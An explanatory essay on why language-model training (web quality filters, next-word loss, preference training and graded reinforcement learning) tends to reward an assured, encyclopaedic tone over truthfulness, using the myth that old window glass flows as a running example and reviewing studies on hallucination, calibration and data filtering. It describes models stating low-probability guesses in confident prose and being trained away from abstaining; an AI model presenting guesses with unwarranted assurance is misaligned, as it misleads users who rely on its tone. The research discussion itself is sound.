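# Why training criteria reward authoritative tone over truthfulness in language models

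## How language models are trained, and where truth could enter

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers adjust its billions of numerical parameters until its output scores well on some measure, at first against text from the web and later against examples of good answers or grades. The resulting assistants are right about a great deal, but they often still sound like experts when they are wrong. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the tools may be making things up less often, but that they still present their errors in smooth and very assured prose.

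Visitors to old buildings sometimes ask why some window panes are thicker at the bottom. One answer is, "Glass is a supercooled liquid. Over the course of centuries it flows downward under its own weight, and the lower portion of a historic pane is consequently thicker than the upper." Another is, "I think it's mostly down to how they made the glass, not anything that happened later. Old panes often came out uneven, and my guess is that the glaziers tended to put the heavy edge at the bottom. I'm not certain about that last part."

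The flowing-glass answer is false, because glass at room temperature does not flow visibly in a few centuries. The uneven-pane answer is true. Glassmakers used to spin molten glass into large discs of varying thickness, so the panes they cut from them varied too. Yet the false answer is the one that sounds like an encyclopaedia. In all the explanations examined here, a model learns to give that answer because of a training criterion, meaning any rule that decides what a model learns from or what earns it a reward. Developers use several such criteria to train one assistant, and the criteria differ considerably in what goes into them.

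### The stages of training

Few developers disclose their whole training process. Two that do are the Allen Institute for AI and the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the Allen Institute's models from web data to the final assistant, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) does the same for six models from the Institute of Foundation Models.

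Developers first choose the text to train on. A web crawl contains far more than they want, so after removing spam and duplicates they apply a quality filter, a classifier that scores each document. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish chatbot conversations and explanatory forum answers from ordinary web pages. Such a filter scores how closely a page's wording resembles the preferred examples, without checking whether its claims are true. A page that says old windows are thicker at the bottom because glass flows may score higher or lower than one that says the glass was spun unevenly, but the difference doesn't depend on which explanation is correct.

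Next the model learns to predict the chosen text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the next-word loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this needs no human labels, because each token serves as the label for the tokens before it. A sentence's truth affects the loss only insofar as true sentences are more common in the text than false ones. About ten trillion tokens of *K2-Horizon*'s pre-training text are synthetic, and the team left most of that text unverified, including mathematical solutions. The team reasoned that a document containing "2+2=5" has one wrong label among thousands of useful ones, and that deleting the document would waste the rest.

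The result so far is a base model, which continues text but does not yet reliably behave as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-word loss but applies it to examples of good replies to users' requests. The loss depends on the wording of the example, so it rewards an exact copy even when the example is false. Truth can enter only through the people or programs that choose the examples. Ettinger and colleagues took most of their examples from other language models. They ran test cases on much of the code and checked whether replies followed formatting instructions, but their filters for ordinary conversation looked for problems such as unfinished reasoning and excessive repetition, which have little to do with factual accuracy. *K2-Horizon* did screen for truth in one batch of factual questions, generating four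 attempts at each and keeping only those that were fully correct or declined to answer.

In preference-based training, a rater compares two answers to the same request and marks one as better. In the older form of the method, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026) summarises, developers first train a reward model on these preferences and then train the assistant to earn high scores from it. A simpler form, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. Both methods use only which answer won, not why, so a rater who checked the facts and a rater who went by how the answer sounded produce the same kind of data. The pairs can also be made without a rater. For the reasoning version of their model, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. This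 favours truth to the extent that the larger model is more often right, but it also favours anything else that distinguishes the larger model's answers, including their style.

Reinforcement learning on graded tasks usually comes last, though *K2-Horizon* puts a final round of imitation after it for its largest model. The assistant now writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Truth is most likely to enter at this stage, because the grader may have the right answer. The mathematics grader that Ettinger and colleagues used compares the result with a reference solution, and their code grader runs tests. For open-ended conversation, they had another language model score the "quality" of the reply between 0 and 1, with no reference answer. Even a grader with a reference answer scores only the result, not the assistant's grounds for it, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation.

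### What makes a voice authoritative

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language suited to a particular situation. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tracks a model's register during training, looking separately at formatting, sentence structure and stance markers, which are words such as "must" or "perhaps" that show how committed a writer is to a claim. The authoritative register is the style of expert or institutional writing. It is formal, impersonal, well organised and mostly free of hedges, which are wordings that mark a claim as uncertain ("I think", "my guess"). The two-sentence flowing-glass answer is in this register. It opens with a definition, uses a technical term, links its reasoning with "consequently" and never uses "I". The uneven-pane answer uses contractions, the first person and several hedges.

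The absence of hedges is thus only one part of the authoritative register. Formality is another, and the two can vary independently. Scientific papers, for example, are formal but full of hedges. Someone could rewrite the uneven-pane answer as "The variation in thickness is probably attributable to the method of manufacture", which is formal but hedged, or as "Nah, they just couldn't make it flat", which is informal and unhedged.

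Confidence can mean either the probability that a model assigns to an answer or the certainty that its words convey. These can differ, since a model can give an answer a probability of 40% and then state it flatly. Calibration is agreement between confidence, in either sense, and how often the model is right. If a calibrated model attaches "70% sure" to each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be correct. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It differs from hedging because a hedge such as "probably the spinning" still gives an answer, which can be wrong.

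Fluency, length and formatting are the other features that are hard to separate. Both answers about the window are fluent, but the true one is longer, which might help it with a rater who likes detail or hurt it with a rater in a hurry. Either answer could have bullet points and bold type. When a rater picks a long, formal, confident answer with headings over a short, chatty one, that choice alone doesn't show which features the rater preferred. Studies often let several of these features vary together, so readers should check what was held fixed before deciding what a result shows.

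### Three claims that are easily confused

Explanations of the flowing-glass answer rely on three different claims about training criteria, any one of which could be enough to explain it. The first is that truth itself doesn't affect the score, so correcting a false answer without changing its style makes no difference. The second is that a more authoritative style raises the score even if the content stays the same. The third is that the criterion rewards commitment, so an answer with a good chance of being wrong still scores better on average than an abstention.

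Next-word prediction is blind to whether a text is true. Suppose the myth that glass flows in old windows appears in more documents than its correction does. The model then learns to answer questions about those windows with the myth. Since people who explain the physics of glass mostly do so in textbook prose, the model also learns to answer in that style, even though nobody has rewarded the tone. If the documents had been right, the same process would have produced a correct answer in the same tone.

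A reward for tone itself would arise differently. Suppose a rater who cannot check facts about glass compares an assured false answer about the window with a hesitant true one, and chooses the false one because it reads like a reference work. Many such choices push the assistant towards that voice on any topic. On this account, a true answer in the same voice would have won just as easily, and a chatty, hesitant version of the myth would have lost. Because the two answers differ in both truth and tone, a choice between them cannot distinguish a preference for tone from mere indifference to truth. Making that distinction also requires testing an assured true answer and a hesitant false one.

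Grading that rewards a model for committing to an answer can indirectly lead it to repeat the false story that old window glass flows, even though a grader with a reference would mark that story wrong and an accurate, hedged answer right. Suppose the model gives the story a probability of 40% and every rival less. If a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong one and "I don't know" both score 0, then stating the best guess scores 0.4 on average and abstaining scores 0. Over thousands of questions like this one, training removes the abstentions, so when a user later asks about the window, the model gives its best guess, which happens to be false. This grading doesn't penalize "probably", so it does not by itself explain the expert tone, but it gives the model no reason to drop a tone it learned in earlier stages of training.

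Developers can change these incentives. On factual questions, *K2-Horizon* awards 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for abstaining, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 25%. The 40% guess about the window would still be worth making. If the question omits a product or date that the answer depends on, abstaining scores 1 and any attempt scores 0. *TruthRL* (2025) goes further by subtracting points for false statements, with separate weights for correct answers, abstentions and false statements.

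The literature does not always separate these claims. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which is a claim about commitment. A short talk of the same name adds a claim about blindness, that base models "can't tell fact from fiction", and says that post-training then penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. As a remedy it proposes behavioural calibration, in which the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a stated target. Neither argument involves tone. *The Polite Liar* (2025), by contrast, says that raters mark down answers which refuse, admit uncertainty or give little information, and concludes that training rewards confident assertion. But a rater could dislike any one of these without minding the others: refusing is abstention, admitting uncertainty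 may be only a hedge, and giving little information is largely a matter of length.

The distinction matters in practice because fixing one fault may not fix the others. Giving the grader a reference answer lets it check whether a response is correct, but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. One assistant's training could also have all three faults: the filter might be unable to tell true from false, the raters might favor an authoritative tone, and the final grading might reward guesses. Sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to the user's own views, is a separate problem, since the visitor who asks about the window has expressed no view.

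### Why tone is a fair cue, and where it fails

It is reasonable to trust formal prose, because authors who are careful with their facts tend to be careful with their sentences, and editors check both. The invented figures below describe a thousand documents, each making one claim. The rows on popular myths are included in the totals above them.

| Documents | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
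| All subjects, formal | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| All subjects, informal | 420 | 180 | 70% |
| Popular myths only, formal | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Popular myths only, informal | 12 | 18 | 40% |

Suppose a reader draws one formal and one informal document at random, learns that exactly one of them is true, and bets on the formal one. Across all subjects, the formal document is the true one with weight 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the false one with weight 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the reader wins about four times in five. On popular myths, the weights are 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, so the reader loses two times in three. This pattern might arise when one textbook copies the flowing-glass story from another while the correction circulates for years among hobbyists and in forum threads. Readers rely on tone in cases like these because on easier questions they can tell which document is right.

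Language models also make formal style a weaker sign of truth, in a way that careless textbooks do not. Among human authors, formal style is evidence of accuracy because it tends to go with training, effort and an editor. A model can write anything in that style without extra effort. If a model is right 78% of the time, which is the overall share of true documents in the table, and it writes everything formally, then its formal answers are true 78% of the time, and a reader who expects the usual 90% trusts them too much. Polish is an even worse guide when a rater compares two answers by the same model, because a difference in polish need not reflect any difference in expertise. A rater who relies on it may be applying a rule that worked well for telling a physicist from a tour guide, whose expertise did differ.

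## Data filters that select for encyclopaedic style

Developers use quality filters to score billions of web pages, far too many for people to read. If formal pages score higher, formal text makes up more of the model's training data, and the model can pick up an expert's tone before anyone has compared or rewarded its answers.

### How a filter is built

Some filters start from texts that developers already consider good. OpenAI used one for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and popular online articles as good examples, and the same amount of text from random web pages for contrast. The model uses a page's words and short phrases to estimate how likely the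 page is to belong to the good set, and this estimate is the page's quality score. Developers can keep every page above a threshold or, as with GPT-3, sample pages at random, favouring higher scores.

Other filters are trained to predict grades. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, made FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection. The team had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running such a large model over the whole crawl would have cost too much, so the team trained a far smaller one to predict the grades. They ran the smaller model on every page and kept those with a rounded score of 3 or more, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

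The grading instructions give points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and a clear, consistent writing style, and they compare a good page to a textbook chapter. They do not mention accuracy. Llama may still give a lower grade to a page with an error it recognises, but the small model learns only from Llama's grades and cannot look anything up.

Neither procedure checks whether claims are true. Reference texts may well be more accurate than the average web page, since encyclopaedias and newspapers have editors, but the classifier learns their wording, not how the editors check facts. It can filter out falsehoods written in distinctive language, such as advertisements for miracle cures, but it is unlikely to catch a false sentence that differs from a true one by a single "not".

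### Tests with news outlets and rewritten pages

To see whether the GPT-3 filter favours reliable text, Gururangan and colleagues used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. They found no significant difference between the two score distributions (p = 0.085). With this many articles, their test would normally detect a gap of about two percentage points between the shares of the two groups below a given score, so any overall difference is probably small.

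However, the comparison is between outlets, not claims. An outlet with a poor record still publishes correct football results, and a respected one can repeat the story about window glass. Both kinds also write in the style of news, which is among the styles in the filter's good examples. The result shows that the filter does not separate outlets by reputation, but not how it would score a true and a false version of the same article.

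The same filter did respond to style. Gururangan and colleagues analysed 10,000 opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers, controlling for topic. Pieces that used a first- or second-person pronoun scored 5 percentage points lower, and each doubling of length added 9 points. The pronoun effect, unlike the length effect, fits a preference for an impersonal, authoritative register. Topic mattered more than either, with a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points above one about food. Since different students wrote these pieces, the ones without "I" or "you" may also have differed in ways the analysis did not account for.

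In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. They then compared both versions of each page by running them through the FineWeb-Edu filter and two similar filters from NVIDIA.

| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted at threshold 3 |
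|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts pages that scored 2 or less in their original form. Its figures come from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the body reports that figure for the Mixtral filter.

One of the pages was a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version has a heading and describes what "a user" did. These changes raised the review's FineWeb-Edu score from 0.52 to 2.76. Hugging Face's team rounded scores before applying the threshold, so the rewritten review would count as educational. Rewriting a worksheet on binary code hardly changed its score, which was already 4.17.

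This is good evidence that the filters reward style itself, provided that the rewriting left the content unchanged. However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some inaccuracies. The effect is also limited, since even the most affected filter newly admitted only about one page in fourteen. The experiment cannot show whether an error lowers a page's score, because it contains no pairs in which one version is true and the other false.

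The problem may come partly from the large models whose grades the filters learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students grade each of 100 documents by the FineWeb-Edu instructions. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most under rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

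A filter affects the assistant only through the text it lets in. *The FineWeb Datasets* gives some idea of this effect by comparing the perplexity of models trained with and without the educational filter. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. Filtering lowered it on scientific papers from 32.3 to 23.4 and raised it on Reddit posts from 23.8 to 29.9. On one sample of Wikipedia it made almost no difference (8.7 against 8.6). The filtered model was thus better at predicting academic prose and worse at predicting conversation, even though the team had told Llama to concentrate on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. Scientific papers and Reddit posts differ in subject as well as tone, so these figures do not show how much of the change was due to style.

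### Why developers filter anyway

Developers use these filters because models trained on the filtered pages score higher on tests. In the FineWeb experiments, a model trained on the educational pages scored 37% on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 33% for a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered FineWeb text. On ARC, which has school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used the same grading instructions with a different method of selecting pages, and its models beat ones trained on randomly chosen pages across eight common tests.

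These tests mark answers as right or wrong, so a filter that let in mostly falsehoods would be unlikely to raise the scores. One would expect these gains if formal, well-organised pages are true more often than other pages, but the gains could also arise without any improvement in accuracy. A filter that selects school material gives the model more pages about exam subjects, which alone should help it answer exam questions. A handful of popular myths would barely affect the total score either way.

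*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) examines why filtering helps. It points out that if a classifier separates reference texts from web pages as well as possible, a page's score is R / (R + W), where R is the page's probability among the reference texts and W is its probability on the ordinary web. A page that is nine times as likely among the reference texts as on the web scores 0.9, even if it is rare in both, while a page that is equally likely in both scores 0.5, however typical it is of the reference texts. A page therefore scores well only if it is unlike the ordinary web as well as like the reference texts. With Wikipedia as the reference, the filter favours whatever most distinguishes Wikipedia from other websites, which plausibly includes impersonal, orderly prose.

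In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, stricter filtering generally made small models better at school science questions, but with most reference sets it eventually made them worse at predicting the reference texts. The benefit therefore does not come simply from making the training data more like those texts. The researchers attribute much of it to the removal of bad pages, and they advise developers to use filters for that purpose instead of to select a small elite collection.

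Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the filter scores measure quality. They reasoned that if one set of pages is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should predict even the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set does. This mostly held when the dirty set contained pages with scrambled words, but not when they used filter scores to separate clean pages from dirty ones. They concluded that the scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject. They did not check whether the pages were true.

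Developers may eventually be able to do without such filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and on filtered versions of the same samples. They then measured how well the models predicted other text, including text from FineWeb-Edu. Filtering helped the smallest models, but larger ones did better with unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Extrapolating to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered data would start to give better results at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Filtering is still useful for now, because that is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs.

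Mohri and colleagues also roughly checked how much false text the crawl contains. For questions from four MMLU subjects, they searched for pages with matching keywords and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In all four subjects, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one, although most pages neither supported nor contradicted the answer.

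This suggests that true statements on ordinary exam topics are far more common than false ones in web training data, with or without a filter. It is weaker evidence about popular myths, where the balance could be quite different. Mohri and colleagues give false text that looks identical to high-quality text as an example of data that would do harm, though they did not find much of it. A filter that scores pages by style would let such text through.

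### Filters that grade accuracy

Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) note in *propella-1* that since FineWeb-Edu, developers have mostly relied on a single quality score per page, which mixes several properties. Newer systems often grade the properties separately, but many still leave out accuracy. *CuraWeb* (2026) removes pages that fall short on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) defines quality as a page's cleanliness, coherence and "expected learning value".

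A few filters do try to grade correctness. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 23.6 billion web pages from the company Essential AI, labels each page for technical correctness, and the company uses these labels to select pages on mathematics, programming and medicine. A small model, trained on a larger model's labels, assigns them. Essential AI compared the larger model's labels with those of two leading models of the time, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on correctness for random pages was 0.52, compared with an average of 0.74 across all twelve kinds of label. The definitions also mix truth with formality. The top grade calls for "formal proofs" and "mastery of material", so a correct forum post about old window panes could lose marks for lacking them.

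*Introspective X Training* (2026) has a language model give each document five grades, one of them for "fact density/accuracy". That grade combines how many facts a document contains with whether they are right, so a document with many false claims and one with a few accurate claims could get similar grades.

In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) separate accuracy from other qualities more clearly. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, choose the more accurate excerpt from pairs of short excerpts, then trained a smaller model on those choices to score single texts. They did the same for engagement and teaching structure, and instructed GPT-4.1-mini not to let length affect its choices. Neither model consults an outside source, so if GPT-4.1-mini has learned the story about flowing glass as fact, a textbook that repeats it may score well for accuracy.

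Garrod and colleagues took pages that had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter and kept the 16% that were in the top half on all three scores. A small model trained mainly on these pages averaged 39.0% over nine tests, compared with 38.1% for one trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the gain on MMLU was close to zero. They also trained a model on pages mistakenly selected with a looser threshold for accuracy and a stricter one for teaching structure, and it averaged 39.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly chance, but there is no evidence here that the accuracy score was what helped.

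## What next-word prediction can and cannot tell apart

Whatever text gets through the filters, a model learns from it by way of the next-word loss. For a text made of the tokens w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the loss is

L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

where p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to the last token after reading all the earlier ones. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the average of L over all the texts. The formula contains the words and the model's probabilities, and nothing about whether the words are true.

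### A true and a false statement in equal numbers

Suppose that the words "Old panes are thicker at the bottom because" appear many times in the training text. Half the time "the glass has flowed" follows, and half the time "glassmakers made them uneven", always in the same style. If a model gives the true ending a probability of q and the false one 1 − q, its average loss on the ending is

−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

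The average loss is lowest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.69. A model that had worked out the physics and set q at 0.9 would have a loss of 1.20, so training would push q back towards 0.5. If the myth appeared in 70% of the texts, the best value of q would be 0.3, and a model that always wrote the most likely ending would repeat the myth every time.

The model splits its probability evenly between the two explanations, but both endings use the same confident tone, so it gives that tone a probability close to 1. Training doesn't reward it for writing "it was either the flow or the manufacture", because none of the texts contain such a sentence. Its uncertainty therefore leads it to give different answers on different occasions, all in the same confident tone.

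The training loss does not distinguish true statements from false ones, and theorists sometimes build this limitation into their definitions. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala for studying hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce. In that framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it writes something absent from Wikipedia, and a myth that Wikipedia repeated would count as a fact.

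In real training text, one version of a story is usually more common than another, and a model may also learn to give more weight to the version in formal prose. Even when frequency and style are equal, the model could still favour the true version, because true statements may help it predict other true statements and errors may be harder to predict than right answers.

### The company that true statements keep

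Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that this holds for text in general, and that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that can distinguish false statements from true ones will predict the next statement better, which lowers its loss.

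They tested the idea in an artificial language that has no style at all. Each text consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the texts both attributes are right, and in the rest both are random. When there are very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of text it is reading lowers a model's loss on the second attribute by

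H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The gain is largest, at one bit (0.69 nats), when half the texts are true. When 99% are true it is only 0.08 bits, yet a small model still learned the distinction. Within its first 1,000 training batches, the model memorised the right attributes and gave them a probability near 1 even in false texts. After about 7,500 batches, its internal activity began to separate true texts from false ones, and around the same time it began to give the right second attribute a lower probability whenever the first was wrong.

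The model thus learned to detect false statements and used this to predict more of them. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. They had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. It gave the right answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones.

It is less clear how strongly falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. The annotators labelled about 2% of these events false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a meeting did not take place would contain a "false" event, so the clustering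 need not mean that writers who get one thing wrong tend to get others wrong.

Even where the clustering is real, it favours any claim that usually appears alongside accurate ones, true or false. In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows its subject. If otherwise reliable textbooks repeat the myth about flowing glass, the true statements around it would make a model more likely to predict it.

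### Errors that follow a rule

A problem in arithmetic has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the right answer might be easier for a model to predict. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one collection the errors were random slips, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In another the errors were coherent, meaning that all the errors for a given type of problem came from one false rule. For instance, every wrong solution that multiplied out a bracket might use a(b + c) = ab + c.

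Researchers usually measure a model's preference by pairing the right solution with one wrong solution and counting how often the model gives the right one a higher probability. Krestnikov shows that this measure is biased when errors can take several forms. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are right and that the wrong half are spread evenly over ten possible mistakes. It gives the right solution a probability of 50% and each mistake 5%. The right solution is more probable in every pair, so pair accuracy is 100%, but the model would still write a wrong solution half the time.

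Krestnikov therefore compares the right solution with every wrong one that the error-making program could have produced:

share = P(right) / [P(right) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

A model that merely copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, share | One false rule, share | One false rule, share at equal length |
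|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

For the largest model in the table, the right solution's share is 9 points above neutral and pair accuracy is 37 points above it, so pair accuracy, the usual measure, makes the preference look four times as large. A second collection of problems gave almost the same share at that size, 59.4%. Small models spread some probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares do not mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related collection without errors, the smallest put only 64% of its probability on the right solution, while the largest put 99.7%.

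The right solution had no advantage over a single false rule at any size. Its share fell slightly below 50%, but the wrong solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Roughly half of the shortfall disappears in problems where the right and wrong solutions had the same length (last column of the table).

Frequency mattered a great deal for these coherent errors. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models assigned the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, this rose to 90% of pairs. Pairs are a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong solution. Random errors influenced the models much less. Even when they outnumbered the correct solutions four to one, the largest model in the table gave the correct solution a share of 36%, compared with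 the 20% it would have given by copying frequencies.

Krestnikov also tried errors that look varied but follow a pattern. The wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus one of ten fixed amounts, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. In models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, the right solution's share fell to about 43% to 45%, compared with 54% to 57% for random errors. At 474 million parameters, however, its share was still 65% when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern produced. The lower share therefore does not show that the models had come to favour the false answers. The pattern may only have made them less sure of the right answer, and Krestnikov's data cannot separate the two explanations.

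In an earlier version of the work, Krestnikov argued that training favours truth because a true system takes less information to describe than a false one. The main evidence was that pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when errors followed two rules, chosen at random for each problem, instead of one. But the correct answer's share of the probability was about 48% in both cases, so accuracy rose only because the errors' share was split between two kinds of error. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that more complicated falsehoods lose more, along with the claims that coherent errors do better than the truth and that the preference for truth appears in models of every size.

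One result does not fit the remaining pattern. When the errors added the same fixed amount to one multiplication and left the rest of the working intact, the 86-million-parameter model still favored the right solution 55.6% of the time, even though these errors also follow a single false rule. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, and nobody yet knows which kinds of consistent error give this result.

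The story about flowing glass is more like the single false rule than like random slips, since people who repeat it all give the same reason. A forgotten date of birth is more like a random slip, because people misremember it in different ways. Lin, Hilton and Evans had already used a test called TruthfulQA in 2022 to show that language models repeat falsehoods common among people. Krestnikov presents the experiment with one false rule as a controlled version of that observation.

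These numbers are weak evidence of how commercial assistants behave, and Krestnikov makes no claims about such systems. Even the largest model is small by current standards and was trained for less than one full pass over 500,000 short texts. The better measure also works only when someone can list every possible error, which is rarely feasible in ordinary prose. Krestnikov tested Wikipedia paragraphs that consistently replaced "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo", and the small models again showed no preference for the true version. But a model trained on much of the web also learns from text about viscosity and the history of glassmaking, which could count against the myth, while the artificial problems contain no comparable evidence.

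### Facts that appear only once

A model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Kalai and Vempala proved an early result of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it to questions and abstentions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The other half of the article is about grading.

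They start from the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. To take the test, a language model accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

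The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

The model can fail the test by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. It accepts an error when it gives that error a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes write it. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, half that threshold, which gives the factor of 2. When the model rejects valid statements, those statements still make up a share of the training text. A calibrated model must give about that same share of its probability to everything it rejects, including errors. The rejected group contains at most V valid statements, each with a probability of 1/E or less, so they account for at most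 V/E of the total. The rest goes to errors.

No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, for example, so a model cannot recognise the right date for someone it has never read about. To estimate how common such people are, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of one-off items in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many people's birthdays appear only in a single obituary, there are probably many others whose birthdays do not appear at all. The errors come from these unseen people, and the model may well have memorised every date it saw once.

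For facts without any pattern, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and E is the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose a model reads a billion statements of people's birthdays and 20% of them are singletons. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 0.0055. The third is 0.0050. A perfectly calibrated model must then give a wrong date at least 19% of the time. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate falls to 7.7%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorises every date in its training text and guesses evenly among the possible dates for everyone else. In the example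 with a billion statements, it would be wrong just under 20% of the time.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. It escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated, but the next-word loss penalises it heavily. Suppose every training text about a birthday states a date. For a person missing from its training data, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of about 5.9, while one that gives "I don't know" 99% and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates has a loss of 10.5. The people who wrote the texts knew the dates, and the model learns to state dates as often as they did without having their knowledge. According to Kalai and colleagues, whose bound already allows for abstentions, adding them to the text would not fix this. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the text does, which may not match how often it lacks the answer.

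The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Relaxing these assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The assumption of calibration matters more, because without it the bound can be uninformative. Kalai and colleagues justify it by pointing out that if a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would lower its loss. Training should therefore correct this error in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment. In their 2025 preprint, they note that the analysis applies to any method that tries to reproduce the distribution of its training text, not only to predicting one word at a time.

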